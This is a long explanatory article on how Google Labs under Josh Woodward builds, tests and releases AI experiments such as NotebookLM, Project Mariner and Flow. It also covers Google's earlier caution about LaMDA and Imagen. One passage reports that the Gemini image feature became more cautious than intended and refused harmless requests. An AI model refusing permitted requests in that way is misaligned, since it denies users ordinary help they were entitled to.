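# Josh Woodward on how Google Labs builds and releases AI experiments

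## Google's caution before ChatGPT and the return of Google Labs

Google Labs is the unit of Google that builds new AI products from scratch. It releases them early, labels them experiments, and later expands them, hands them to another part of the company or shuts them down. Its best-known product is NotebookLM, a tool that answers questions from documents the user supplies. Josh Woodward leads Labs, and since April 2025 he has also run the Gemini app, Google's consumer AI assistant. In interviews from 2022 to October 2026, he has said that a handful of people work on each project, that they get a product to users within 50 to 100 days, and that they base early decisions on how those users react.

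Labs took its present form while critics were faulting Google for holding back its AI models. By 2022 the company had some of the strongest text and image models in existence, but it kept them from general use while two smaller firms, OpenAI and Stability AI, released theirs. Whether Labs addresses that criticism depends on why Google held back.

### The first Labs and the second

The first Google Labs was a public website where anyone could try products that Google's engineers were still working on. MediaPost's *Google Labs Returns With Futuristic AR, VR Focus* dates it from 2002 to 2011 and counts Google Maps, Google Scholar and Google Docs among its products. Aparna Chennapragada, a product manager there, told Goss in *Google Labs a big success story for search giant* that an ordinary idea could take three years to reach the public, while Labs could release it early, "a little rough around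 the edges", and let users' comments shape it. Colleagues tried each prototype first and criticised it freely. Many of the ideas came from the one day a week that Google let engineers spend on their own projects, and Chennapragada thought even a one per cent success rate was pretty good. Much of what Woodward now says about Labs matches her account.

Google announced in July 2011 that it would close the Google Labs site. Chief executive Larry Page wanted to put more effort into fewer products, and the company titled its announcement "More wood behind fewer arrows", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google says it's winding down Google Labs* (2011). Bill Coughran, a senior vice president, explained that Google had learned "a huge amount" from releasing early prototypes but now needed greater focus, according to AFP's *Google Labs shutting down* (2011).

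Google revived the Labs name in November 2021, at first only inside the company. A reorganisation put its augmented- and virtual-reality projects, a 3D video-conferencing booth and an in-house incubator named Area 120 into one group under Clay Bavor, a vice president who had earlier led Gmail and Google Drive. 9to5Google's *Google reorg creates new ‘Labs’ group focused on ‘high-potential, long-term projects’* reports that Area 120 had been three layers below Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, even though Pichai had to approve every project that left it. Bavor now reported to Pichai directly. MediaPost reported that Google had no plans to make Labs a public brand again, but it did so in 2023, according to AI Engineer's *AI experimentation and product incubation*.

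Woodward dates the restart slightly later. In Sequoia Capital's *How Google Labs is Pushing the Frontier of AI Applications* (March 2025), he said that the old Labs "went dormant for a while" and that the new one began about three years before the interview, which would mean early 2022. The dates may differ only because he was counting from when the group turned towards AI. In an October 2026 conversation with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky, published in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *Google Labs负责人Josh Woodward称AI产品创新需小团队快速验证，大团队可能拖慢进度* (2026), he recalled that Labs was exploring several other fields when it started and only later put everything into AI. Both dates fall before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Google cannot have restarted Labs in response to it.

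Woodward credits Bavor with restarting Labs, but Woodward was also there early. Google's speaker page for its 2022 developer conference lists him as a senior director of product management in Labs. He had previously helped lead the early work on Chromebook laptops and on Next Billion Users, Google's effort to serve people new to the internet. In the summer of 2022, he and Bavor recruited the writer Steven Johnson, who later co-founded NotebookLM. Android Police reported that Bavor left in 2023 to start an AI company with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Woodward later became the head of Labs.

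Woodward took on a second job in April 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks*, reported from internal memos that he would replace Sissie Hsiao as head of the Gemini app and remain head of Labs. The Gemini job is much larger in scale, and Woodward said in the October 2026 interview that Gemini had more than a billion users.

### What Google withheld, and why

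The criticism of Google centred on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, and Imagen, a model that produced pictures from written descriptions. According to Google Research's 2022 project page, *Imagen*, the model scored 7.27 on a standard test of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, while OpenAI's DALL-E 2 scored 10.39. Lower scores are better. Human raters also preferred Imagen in side-by-side comparisons, both for the quality of the pictures and for how well they matched the descriptions. Google ran these tests itself, but the results make it hard to argue that it held Imagen back because the model could not compete.

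Still, Google Research did not release the code or a public demo. It cited the risk of misuse and said it would look for a way to balance the value of outside auditing against the dangers of unrestricted access.

Most of its explanation concerned the training data. Models like Imagen learn from huge collections of images and captions that researchers take from the web and mostly do not vet. The Imagen team had filtered part of its material, but it had also used a public dataset, LAION-400M, which contains pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Small internal assessments found some of the consequences. Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes, and its pictures were worse when they included people. The team added that researchers had done comparatively little work on how to measure social bias in image generators, which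 left it without an agreed standard for judging the model fit to release. It would not open Imagen to the public "without further safeguards in place", which left a later release possible.

Public access in the meantime was narrow. In August 2022 Google let people try LaMDA in a few structured scenarios through its AI Test Kitchen app, and in November it announced that Imagen would join the app, limited to designing imaginary cities and small monsters. In a report on the launch quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Text-To-Image AI Model Imagen Is Getting Its First (Very Limited) Public*, The Verge contrasted these limits with OpenAI and Stability AI "rushing to commercialize" their image models, and asked whether Google would ever feel its systems were safe enough for general use. Woodward was the Google manager who explained the limits to The Verge, so he was part of this cautious period as well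 as what came after it.

About a week after ChatGPT's release, Google employees took up a complaint that observers had already made, asking at a company-wide meeting whether Google was losing its lead to less careful rivals. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, which relays reporting by CNBC, Pichai and Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, answered that if a Google chatbot made bad mistakes, people might lose confidence in the company's other, more trusted products. A start-up with little to lose did not face that risk. Dean also mentioned bias, toxicity and safety, especially for systems tied to search, and said that some publicly available models "make stuff up" when they are unsure. He said Google did want to put such models into real products, but "it's super important we get this right".

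Other Google executives also spoke cautiously. At a conference on 5 December 2022, James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, stressed an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges", according to *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* (Robison, 2022). But by February 2023, one of Google's AI teams had been asked in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2023).

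The reasons on the Imagen page differ from those given at the staff meeting, and they do not answer the critics equally well. The Imagen team wrote its objections down before ChatGPT existed and tied them to faults it had found in the model, so critics cannot dismiss them as a later excuse. But the same objections applied to any company with a similar model, and OpenAI and Stability AI released theirs anyway. The reputational argument from the staff meeting does explain why Google in particular waited, but it is a commercial argument about what Google stood to lose. A critic could accept it and still say that Google's restraint protected the public very little, since people who wanted an image generator or a chatbot used another company's. The best reply is probably that a flawed answer does more damage when it comes from a company people already rely on for facts, which fits Dean's concern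 about search.

### Woodward's reason for bringing Labs back

Woodward explains the return of Labs differently. Greg Thomas, a leadership coach who had worked with him, interviewed him in late 2025. In Thomas's account, *Josh Woodward on Google's AI Revolution*, Woodward said that "doing small things can be hard" for a large organisation with a portfolio of successful products. He called this "one reason we brought back Labs", because the company needed a place that could spot small things with high potential, build them and nurture them. Earlier that year he had told Sequoia Capital that Labs celebrates when a new project reaches 10,000 weekly active users, a number too small to show up on the dashboards of many other groups at Google.

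He describes a problem of attention. A manager whose product serves a billion people has little reason to spend a day on something that serves ten thousand, whatever it might become, so the idea dies without anyone having judged it dangerous. A separate unit with its own definition of success is a sensible remedy.

It is less obviously a remedy for what happened to LaMDA and Imagen, which nobody at Google overlooked for being small. The Imagen team published its reasons for withholding the model, and the chief executive defended the company's slow approach in front of staff. Google's size mattered there too, but for the reason Pichai and Dean gave, that a company with trusted products has more to lose from a bad one. An experimental label might ease that fear by lowering users' expectations, though Woodward does not make this argument to Thomas. He attributes Google's slowness to its scale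 but leaves open whether its caution was right.

Woodward appears not to have responded directly in public to the charge of overcaution. He does not discuss it in the long Sequoia Capital interview or in the exchange with Thomas, and a wider search found no response. His closest remark was to Thomas, when he said that the biggest risk in early work is making something no one wants, and that the longer a team waits to find that out, the worse off it will be. That is an argument for speed, but it does not address the Imagen team's worries about misuse and bias.

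In April 2026, Pichai rejected the idea that Google had missed the first wave of chatbots. He argued on a podcast that Google had systems like LaMDA internally but chose to delay releasing them because of safety concerns and because they were not reliable enough, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). He sounded less sure at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference, where he credited OpenAI with releasing ChatGPT quickly and said that Google's own work had not yet got "to that level", according to Business Chief's *What Does Google CEO Sundar Pichai Really Think of OpenAI?*

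The two statements are consistent if the missing "level" was reliability. But saying that Google chose to wait is more flattering than saying its models were not good enough yet, and Pichai had an obvious interest in the flattering account, which he gave years later. The record from 2022 supports him fairly well on Imagen. The record on LaMDA is thinner and consists mostly of what executives said after ChatGPT came out.

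### Criticism from the other side

Once Google did hurry, it was criticised for rushing rather than for being slow. In February 2023 it previewed Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, and the promotional material included a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 9 per cent of its stock-market value. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, then conceded that the technology was not ready to be a product, according to The Week's *Google didn't believe Bard AI was 'really ready' for a product yet*.

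Google had a worse embarrassment a year later. At the start of February 2024 it added image generation to the Gemini app, the renamed Bard, and about three weeks later it stopped the feature from generating people. According to Albergotti's summary, users who asked for Vikings, Nazis or the Pope had received pictures of women or people of colour. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, traced the failure to two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for a football player would not always produce the same ethnicity, but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. Over time the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests.

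The episode is poor evidence that Google simply swung from timid to reckless. One of the faults was itself an excess of caution. The other looks like an overcorrection of the bias that the Imagen team had described in 2022, in a feature that ran on Imagen's successor, Imagen 2. If anything, the pause suggests the team was right on one narrow point, that pictures of people were the hard part. Google had not solved that problem when it launched the feature. But the pause covered only images of people, so it does not show that Google should have held back the whole model for two years.

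The episode also doesn't count for or against Google Labs, which did not make the image feature. The feature belonged to the Gemini app, which Raghavan described as separate from Google's other products. Hsiao ran the app at the time and for another year, while Woodward was at Labs. Outside opinion had turned again by the time Woodward took over the app in April 2025. When his appointment was reported, Albergotti wrote that Google should now throw "a lot more spaghetti against the wall". He wanted it to follow the example of two Labs projects: NotebookLM and Project Mariner, a prototype in which an AI model operates a web browser for the user.

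## How a project goes from an idea to its first users

According to Woodward, a Labs project starts when leaders choose a broad field, such as the future of software development or of entertainment. A small team then looks for a problem in that field that people want solved, and works quickly towards a first release. Most of what is publicly known about this process comes from Woodward, though Google's history of NotebookLM provides some dates to check his account against.

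### Choosing a field

Woodward told Sequoia Capital that Labs chooses projects partly from the top down and partly from the bottom up. Leaders look for areas that matter to Google as a whole, which he compared to finding "the right pond to fish in". One such area was software development. Google employs tens of thousands of developers whose work AI was clearly going to change, so Labs could build tools for them as well as for outsiders.

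Labs keeps a document of 82 predictions called "Labs is a Collection of Futures". To come up with them, the team imagined travelling to 2028, looking around for five minutes, and coming back to write down what they had seen. One prediction is that knowledge will become "infinitely remixable", so that people can turn material in any form into any other. NotebookLM fits that prediction closely, though Woodward does not say which came first.

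According to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *对话Google Labs负责人* (2026), Woodward told Lenny Rachitsky in October 2026 that 90 or even 99 per cent of the predictions would turn out wrong, but that a team still needs a view of the future. With that many wrong predictions, the document is of little use as a forecast. It probably helps more by giving scattered small teams a shared direction.

Labs also keeps a list of "almost possible" experiences, which current models cannot yet deliver well but soon might. People in Labs try new models and watch what others do with them. When something on the list starts to work, they think about forming a team to build it. Woodward compared this moment to a phase change, such as a liquid becoming a gas.

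In March 2025, Woodward said that Veo 2, Google's video model, took hundreds of computers to run and that each eight-second clip was "obscenely expensive". But he said the cost of text models had fallen 97-fold in a year, and Labs was designing for a time when people would generate five clips at once without thinking about it. His general rule for teams is that a product should benefit as models get smarter, cheaper and faster. If it doesn't, he says, you should "question your existence".

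Woodward told Rachitsky that a new capability has to address an interesting user problem, ideally one that people would pay to have solved. He also said that good ideas rarely come from scheduled brainstorming. They tend to come from people who tinker at weekends or on holiday and then send colleagues a video of the result. NotebookLM and Flow, Labs' tool for making films with AI, both began with a few people who were obsessed with a subject. The leaders' choice of field therefore seems less decisive than the fishing comparison suggests, since they also have to notice what their staff are already obsessed with.

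### The team and the sprint

Reported team sizes vary. In March 2025, Woodward said teams often had four or five people. Later that year, Thomas put the figure at five to seven in a question, and Woodward answered without correcting it. According to Huxiu's summary of the October 2026 conversation, two or three people start an experiment. Teams may have shrunk as AI took over more of the coding, or the figures could describe different stages, with two people starting a project and five finishing it.

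The team chooses the user problem. It has no multi-quarter plan and mostly tries to reach its next milestone, which Woodward admitted other groups at Google might find "a little chaotic". By October 2026 he was describing a multi-year vision that sets the direction and sprints of 50 to 100 days that test whether the team is making progress. Between sprints, people get time to explore more freely so that they have some energy and curiosity left for the next one.

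Woodward counts the days from the idea until users have the product. Project Mariner took 84 days. Labs had noticed that Google's models were becoming able to operate a web browser, and it built Mariner as a Chrome extension because that was quick. Labs released it to trusted testers in December 2024 with blunt limits, such as a ban on buying anything. Flow TV, a showcase of AI-generated video clips, took 86 days (Yang, 2025, *The Google VP on Gemini and NotebookLM Reveals All*).

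Both projects reached users, and Woodward chose to talk about them, so they show that Labs can meet its target but not how often it does. The target is also easier to meet when a product is first released to a limited group of testers, as Mariner was, than when it has to be ready for anyone who wants it.

Woodward's main argument for speed, which he gave Thomas, is that a team may be making something no one wants. In the same interview he listed what teams learn when they show their work to people outside: "The prototypes will be misunderstood; features will land with a thud". They also learn that core assumptions were wrong. A team that works in private for two years will probably learn the same things, but later and after spending much more. Five people working for 100 days use less than a year and a half of one person's time, so Labs can tolerate being wrong fairly often.

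His second argument is that AI changes quickly. In early 2025 he told Sequoia Capital that the leading labs were revising their browser-operating models every month or two. A detailed two-year plan would have relied on guesses about what those models could do, and those guesses would have gone out of date several times before the product launched.

Both arguments concern the risk to the people building the product, who might waste time or plan around the wrong model. They are strongest when a failed experiment does users little harm, as with a dull video tool that people can close.

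### Reading the first reactions

Woodward tells his teams to watch the customer's eyes in the early days instead of dashboards, because the numbers are too small. Product managers, engineers and designers all attend user sessions, and he wants them to notice whether people light up at the prototype. He told Rachitsky that he sets aside daily users, the ratio of daily to monthly users, and the share of people who return after a week. He watches instead for someone leaning forward. According to Yang, he sends teams to coffee shops and university campuses to find such people. He calls the whole process "way more art than science".

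There is a decent statistical case for this. Suppose 20 people try a prototype and eight return the next week. The return rate is 40 per cent, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent, which covers both a poor product and a very good one. By watching the same 20 people, the team can at least see where users got confused and what they tried to do next.

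The first number that matters is 10,000 users. Woodward told Sequoia Capital that these were weekly users, but in the Chinese translation of the Rachitsky interview they are monthly users. The weekly target is harder to reach, because someone who opens the product once a month counts towards the monthly total but not towards most weekly ones. As a product grows further, teams rely more on conventional measures, such as how many visitors become regular users and what it costs to attract each one.

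Teams are also supposed to change the market they are building for, which Woodward thinks product developers often forget because they are busy changing the product. His example was Mariner, which he described as accurate "sometimes" and fast "not at all yet". People usually demonstrated tools like it by having them book a flight or order a pizza, but the trusted testers kept bringing up more routine work. A call centre wanted Mariner to browse alongside customers who needed help, replacing a complicated system for taking over their computers. Salespeople wanted it to update several clumsy business systems after each call. Woodward concluded that Mariner's best customers might be companies.

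What testers said about their jobs was the useful evidence in this case. A pizza order makes a livelier demonstration than a customer database, so a team that considered only how delighted testers looked might have kept building for the wrong people.

Woodward expects a project to change direction three, four or five times before it succeeds or the team gives up, so he wants people to fall in love with the problem, not their first solution. Whisk, an earlier Labs project, let people blend several images and later added animation. He described it to Rachitsky as part of the path to Flow.

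Woodward uses the same test for the Gemini app, and his most specific example of a negative result comes from there. He told Rachitsky that, the day before, a team had been looking forward to launching a new feature when the early data came in. Team members had watched people use it, and the excitement was missing. The product manager said they should not release the feature because it was not good. Woodward thanked her and said he was proud of her.

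Woodward did not name the feature, and the story is his account of his own team. Still, it shows a team using the test to stop a launch it had wanted. The test would be more worrying if all his stories about watching users' eyes ended in a release.

### Stopping, graduating or becoming a business

Woodward says that teams usually know a project has failed before their leaders do. They have tried everything they can think of, and they start to lose enthusiasm. He sees his job as making it safe for them to say so. If a team stops after its hundred-day sprint, he considers that a good outcome because the team doesn't spend more time on a project that isn't working. He told Sequoia Capital that if every project worked, the projects would not be ambitious enough.

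Labs at first planned to build products and hand them over, as a traditional incubator does. AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's models, and the Gemini API, which lets other companies' software use those models, both moved to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI research group. Another project, which went into Google Search, turned six photographs of a shoe into a 3D view that shoppers could rotate. Later, with Veo 2, two or three photographs were enough.

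By March 2025 Labs had become more interested in building businesses of its own. Teams now start by asking whether an idea could become a business and work backwards from there, and they consider graduation a good second result. Labs decided to keep NotebookLM for the foreseeable future because, Woodward said, it was "a different creature" that only AI had made possible.

Woodward told Thomas that an idea can succeed by graduating into an existing Google product or by becoming a standalone product that people will pay for. He put AI Studio in the standalone group, but he had earlier told Sequoia Capital that it graduated to DeepMind. The two outcomes can overlap, since a product can keep its own name and customers after another part of Google takes over running it.

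A commentary in Huxiu's *谷歌AI人才流失与Agent产品掉队* (2026) is much harsher about what happens after launch, accusing Labs of pursuing attention on social media without maintaining its products for the long term. NotebookLM is a counterexample, since Labs was still adding to it two years after its release. The criticism may be fairer for projects that attracted a burst of interest and then disappeared, but some of those are inevitable when Labs deliberately stops most of what it tries.

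### NotebookLM from prototype to podcast

NotebookLM began as a project called "Talk to Small Corpus", which let people ask a language model questions about a piece of text. It was a part-time project at first, with only one full-time engineer, according to Recall's *Behind the product*, a summary of an interview with Raiza Martin, a product manager on the team. *The inside story of building NotebookLM* (Gartenberg, 2025), a history on Google's own blog, dates the idea to mid-2022. Steven Johnson, the writer on the team, told Gartenberg that four or five people working part-time built the first prototype in six weeks.

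Google showed the tool, built by five engineers, at its annual developer conference in May 2023 as Project Tailwind, and released it that July as NotebookLM. The prototype came quickly, but the release came about a year after the idea. This makes the best-known Labs product a poor example of getting from an idea to the public in 100 days. Google employees tested it before the release, though, and Woodward may count them as users.

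The team collected comments through forms in the product and a company-wide chat at Google, and it opened a server on the chat platform Discord to talk to users directly. Those conversations led to the first new features, which let people save an answer as a note, see questions the model suggested about their documents, and follow citations in an answer back to the source. Citations are important in a research tool because they let a reader check whether the document supports the answer.

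Audio Overviews, the feature that made NotebookLM famous, had a different origin. Woodward told Rachitsky that two members of the team came over one evening and played him two AI-generated hosts discussing a record of debates in the British Parliament, and making it interesting. He said he knew at once that they had to pursue it. Woodward demonstrated the feature at the developer conference in May 2024, and Google released it that September.

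Neither Woodward nor Gartenberg traces Audio Overviews to a user's request, and colleagues were the first people to get excited about it. Users wanted other languages from the beginning, and the team planned to add Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the models already worked in many more, so in April 2025 the team added over 80 languages. The number of Audio Overviews that people made each day doubled within two weeks. A few weeks later the team launched a mobile app, another common request, and the total number of users doubled.

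Johnson told Gartenberg that the team looks for the meeting point of "the newly magical and the actually useful". The magical part of NotebookLM, which Google now lists as Gemini Notebook, came mostly from inside Labs, and users did a lot to make the product useful. Woodward also has a practice called Papercuts, in which teams fix small annoyances. This suits a product people already use, but it would not have helped anyone discover that they wanted a podcast about their own documents.

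### What early enthusiasts can show

The people who try Labs products first are unusual. The Google Labs website invites visitors to "be the first to experiment", and some of its projects have a waiting list. Anyone who joins one for unfinished software is probably curious about AI and willing to put up with faults. People who are shown a prototype in a coffee shop are more ordinary, but many will be polite about it because a stranger is watching them react.

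A negative reaction from enthusiasts is therefore more informative than a positive one. If a general consumer product bores them, the wider public is unlikely to love it, so the Gemini product manager was right to take a flat response seriously. An excited response shows only that somebody wants the product, not how many others do or whether they will still want it next month.

The early fun with Audio Overviews shows that excitement about a product can far exceed its usefulness. Lenny's Newsletter accompanied its interview about NotebookLM with links to a video of the AI hosts analysing a document that consisted of two crude words written 1,000 times, and to a discussion of how the hosts had talked for almost nine minutes about a fake paper called "chicken.pdf". People plainly enjoyed this, but their enjoyment was no evidence that they needed help with their research. The later growth in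 use was much better evidence of that need.

Even a negative reaction can mislead when a team is building something that is only almost possible. Mariner was slow and often inaccurate when it reached its first testers. If they had shown little interest, Labs could not easily have known whether they didn't want a browser-operating assistant or just didn't want a slow one. Woodward's two rules conflict here, because he wants to build for next year's models but judges the result by how people react when it runs on this year's. Labs could return a failed idea to its list and retry it when the models improve, but the team would still have to guess whether the idea failed because of the model or because people didn't want it.

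A short demonstration is also poor evidence of reliability over a long task. According to the same Huxiu commentary, Google's fast cycle of release and feedback suits image generators but works badly for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions for the user. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only about 36 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it will succeed about 67 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, so it underestimates the success rate of a system that can notice and correct its mistakes.

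Rare faults are harder still to find. Suppose 10,000 people use an experiment and none of them encounters a particular serious fault. The team can then be about 95 per cent confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the fault affects fewer than three users in 10,000, provided that later users resemble the early ones and that someone would have noticed and reported it. That is reassuring for a small experiment, but in a product with a billion users the same rate would mean up to 300,000 people affected.

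## How Labs works inside a large company

A team of five can build a product in 84 days partly because others at Google have already done the slowest and most expensive work. Google DeepMind trains the models, and Google's cloud business has customers who are eager to try anything new. Woodward told Sequoia Capital that Labs sits outside the product areas, Google's large established divisions. Its teams can "dip in" and work with Search or Chrome, but they can also explore ideas that might disrupt those products.

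### One foot outside, one in DeepMind

Woodward describes Labs as having one foot in the outside world and one inside DeepMind. Labs builds products with startups and tests them with companies of different sizes, some of which have their own equivalents of Labs. From DeepMind, it learns what the newest models can do and, more importantly to Woodward, where the research is going. This probably gives Labs a head start on its list of "almost possible" experiences, since an outside company usually has to wait until a model is released.

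James Manyika, the senior vice president who spoke cautiously about AI in December 2022, now runs Google's research and labs operations, according to Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*. He also runs a team that considers AI's broader consequences. In Big Technology Podcast's *How Google DeepMind Operates & Experiments* (2026), he said that Labs runs about 30 experiments at a time, and that around 80 per cent come from people in Labs. The rest come from employees elsewhere in the company working outside their main job.

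Labs also lets the public test projects that began elsewhere in Google. Learn Your Way, which adapts teaching material to the learner, started with someone in Google Research. Teams there and at DeepMind built Co-Scientist, a tool for scientific discovery, and planned to put it in Labs so other people could test it.

Flow, the filmmaking tool, drew on both the research and the outside contacts. Manyika recalled that he, Woodward, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and a few others wondered what would happen if they combined Google's separate creative tools. Filmmakers told them the clunky first version was not very useful, because they wanted to build a film scene by scene and then join the scenes. Woodward has said Flow began with a few obsessed people, which broadly fits Manyika's account, but few startups could include the head of a leading AI laboratory in that group.

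Manyika also gives senior staff more credit for Audio Overviews than Woodward does. Manyika says Jeff Dean wanted to hear summaries of computer science papers while driving to work, and others then suggested a conversation between two hosts. Woodward's story starts later, when two team members played him a finished example. Both accounts could be true, but in Manyika's the idea didn't come only from the small team.

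### Freedom and a way back

In October 2026, Woodward told Rachitsky, according to Huxiu's summary, that a lab must be free of the existing business's performance targets to make room for odd-looking ideas. But a lab with no commercial or organisational connection to that business may spend years showing what the future could look like without delivering it. A five-person team has no sales force and cannot reach hundreds of millions of people on its own.

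The Google Labs website has a section on experiments that "outgrow the lab". As of September 2026, it included Gemini, which began as Bard, and Flow, which began as VideoFX. It also included NotebookLM, which Labs had chosen to keep, so an experiment can outgrow the lab without leaving Labs.

A lab can be closed even if its experiments become company products. Larry Page closed the first Google Labs even though Maps and Scholar had come out of it. Labs has more recently become interested in building its own businesses, which may protect it better, because a chief executive will find it harder to close a unit that earns money.

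### Tools, hiring and pay

Woodward also has to deal with rules that suit a company of Google's size but hinder a small team. His most detailed example is the hiring of Steven Johnson. Woodward and Clay Bavor had read nearly everything Johnson had written and knew he had spent decades looking for the perfect tool for thought. Bavor cold-emailed him, and they offered him the chance to build that tool at Google.

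Johnson joined as a visiting scholar, but Google had no career track for an author on a product team, so Woodward had to work with someone in human resources to create a role for him. Labs later brought in musicians in the same way, and in March 2025 it was trying to arrange a visiting filmmaker. Woodward thinks such people make a product more than "a cool toy AI feature" because they know how the work is done. He attributes NotebookLM's emphasis on sources and citations to Johnson's habits as a writer. Manyika confirms that Johnson influenced the product, but Woodward is the only source for the story of the new job category.

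Raiza Martin, NotebookLM's product manager, said that when she proposed a Discord server for the product, people at Google asked what Discord was and why she didn't use a Google Group. By her account, she overcame this obstacle by persisting, and the community grew to more than 60,000 people, according to an interview quoted in Creator Economy's *Why are Google's AI Products So Frustrating to Use?*. She also said that it is easier not to release a product than to release one, "especially at a large company", so Labs had evidently not removed every obstacle to releasing products.

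Labs looks for people other employers might undervalue. Woodward said a candidate may look unremarkable on paper but have an interesting record of code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. He likes people who see themselves as underdogs. An internal document, "Labs in a Nutshell", has 16 or 17 points on who thrives at Labs.

He also said that Labs has to make failure normal and think differently about promotion and pay, but he did not tell Sequoia Capital how it does either. At a company that promotes people for launching successful products, an engineer whose project ends after 100 days has little to show for it and a good reason to keep a weak project alive, even if the leader says he is proud of people who stop. Woodward's claim that teams can speak frankly about failure therefore depends heavily on how Labs rewards them afterwards.

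### Who checks an experiment

The obstacles in these stories mostly protected Google's own routines. When a manager works around a missing job category to hire someone, nobody outside the company is worse off. Using Discord differs slightly because it moves users' comments to another company's platform, but the stakes still seem low.

Legal, privacy and safety reviews can also slow a team down, but they exist partly to protect people outside Google. In describing the 50-to-100-day sprint, Woodward does not say who reviews a Labs experiment, when the reviews happen or whether a reviewer can stop a release. Manyika does not say either. A team that reaches users in 84 days might have completed a full review in that time, or it might have had a lighter one because only a few trusted testers would use the product.

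Manyika came closest to describing the process when the podcast's host asked whether Google had become more eager to release things. He said there would always be a "productive tension" at Google over whether a product was ready, and that "we don't always get that right". Google does a lot of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But he said a company can learn only so much that way, and that Google also learns from the public, including people who use a product adversarially. This explains why Google might release a product before finding every fault, but Manyika didn't say how many faults would be too many.

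Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said in the same conversation that models have already been through a lot of testing by the time they reach Google's products, and that teams can then refine them for a particular use. Labs must benefit from this, since it doesn't have to test each model from scratch. But what a team builds with a model needs its own testing. A model that answers questions safely could still do damage once it can click buttons in a browser where the user is logged in to a bank. Labs specialises in new uses, so it probably has more of this testing to do than a team adding a summary button to an existing product.

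Sequoia Capital's interviewers asked whether Labs could use everything Google already knows about a person, such as their searches, email and calendar. Woodward said that most such experiments used the team's own data, and that he had opted in to a lot of them himself. He said Google was still exploring which data was useful and which controls would keep people from feeling they were "just giving it away". Testing on willing staff first is a sensible precaution, but Google employees know far more than most people about what they are agreeing to.

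### The complaint about "labs" labels

Peter Yang, the newsletter writer who later interviewed Woodward, thinks Google has the opposite problem. In March 2025 he wrote in Creator Economy that Google puts everything behind "labs" and "experimental" labels because it lacks "the conviction to release new features to everyone". His example was a feature for editing specific parts of an image, which he considered the best available. Google had put it in AI Studio, next to tools for programmers, so ordinary users had to know that AI Studio existed and then choose an experimental model from a list. OpenAI had just put its own image editing into ChatGPT.

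Yang was criticising Google as a whole, and AI Studio had already moved from Labs to DeepMind. But the complaint also applies to Labs, because the label lets a team release something without promising that it works or will last. The label is fair warning for an unreliable prototype like Mariner, but it is harder to defend when a feature works well and the label mainly lets Google avoid deciding whether to commit to supporting it.

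Access is a related problem. The host of Big Technology Podcast told Manyika that many Labs projects looked interesting but he kept running into waiting lists. "We'll work on that," Manyika replied. The host particularly wanted to try CC, which he described as an experimental productivity agent. By September 2026, CC was listed on the Labs website as an agent for families and households, with a "Try It Now" button. Another experiment, Play with Putty, still had a waiting list.

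Waiting lists limit the damage if something goes wrong and keep computing costs down, but they also mean Labs learns mostly from enthusiasts.

Yang had changed his tone by October 2025, six months after Woodward took over the Gemini app. He introduced Woodward as "one of Google's most beloved leaders" and opened the interview by demonstrating Nano Banana, Google's newer image tool. Woodward later counted its unexpected popularity in Gemini among the highlights of the year. The app had once lacked the image feature Yang wanted, and now it had a popular image tool. Woodward can take some credit for that, though a better model must have helped a good deal.

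### The people who left

Yang also reported that Martin and the core NotebookLM team left Google shortly after he interviewed her in 2024. They went on to found a startup. Their departure is awkward for Labs because they had made its most successful product, and Labs is supposed to give people the speed and freedom of a startup without their having to leave Google.

Woodward says that Labs deliberately recruits founders and former founders, and some of them were always likely to start another company. Success also makes leaving easier, because investors will readily back someone who has just built a famous product. A large company can raise salaries, but it can't easily offer the large share of the business and the final say that a founder gets.

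The departures seem to have done limited damage to NotebookLM. Johnson stayed, and the additional languages and the mobile app arrived afterward. The departures may hurt later projects more. A team that has just taken an idea from a prototype to millions of users knows things that people can't learn from "Labs in a Nutshell", and Google lost much of that experience when the team left.

### One head for Labs and Gemini

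Woodward, who now runs both Labs and the Gemini app, told Rachitsky that the two are similar despite their different sizes. He said both attract people who love building things and are very enthusiastic about AI, and both put users first, Google second, and "our product" third.

Because Woodward runs both Labs and the Gemini app, he can move a Labs idea into Gemini without persuading the head of another division to take it. Labs' work on personal data may be an example. A few weeks before he got the Gemini job, he told Sequoia Capital that some of it would probably appear in the Gemini app. Google's profile page for him, *Josh Woodward*, now features Personal Intelligence, which connects the app to a user's other Google apps. The timing doesn't prove that the feature came from Labs.

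The double role also weakens the reason for having Labs. Labs exists because a manager with a billion users has little time for a product with ten thousand, and Woodward is now in that position. A change that helps one Gemini user in a thousand helps a million people, a hundred times the 10,000 users that Labs celebrates as a milestone. When Thomas asked how he had handled the transition, Woodward said he set aside time to learn from the team, from partners, and from people who loved the app or had stopped using it, but he did not say how he protects time for Labs.

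Labs and Gemini could also compete. Woodward wants Gemini to be the most personal and proactive AI assistant, and Labs offers households its own assistant, CC. If CC proved better, Woodward could move it into Gemini, let the two compete or close it. If Labs and Gemini had separate managers, they would probably argue about this for months, which is slow but forces each side to make its case. Woodward can settle it himself, unless Manyika or someone else above him objects.

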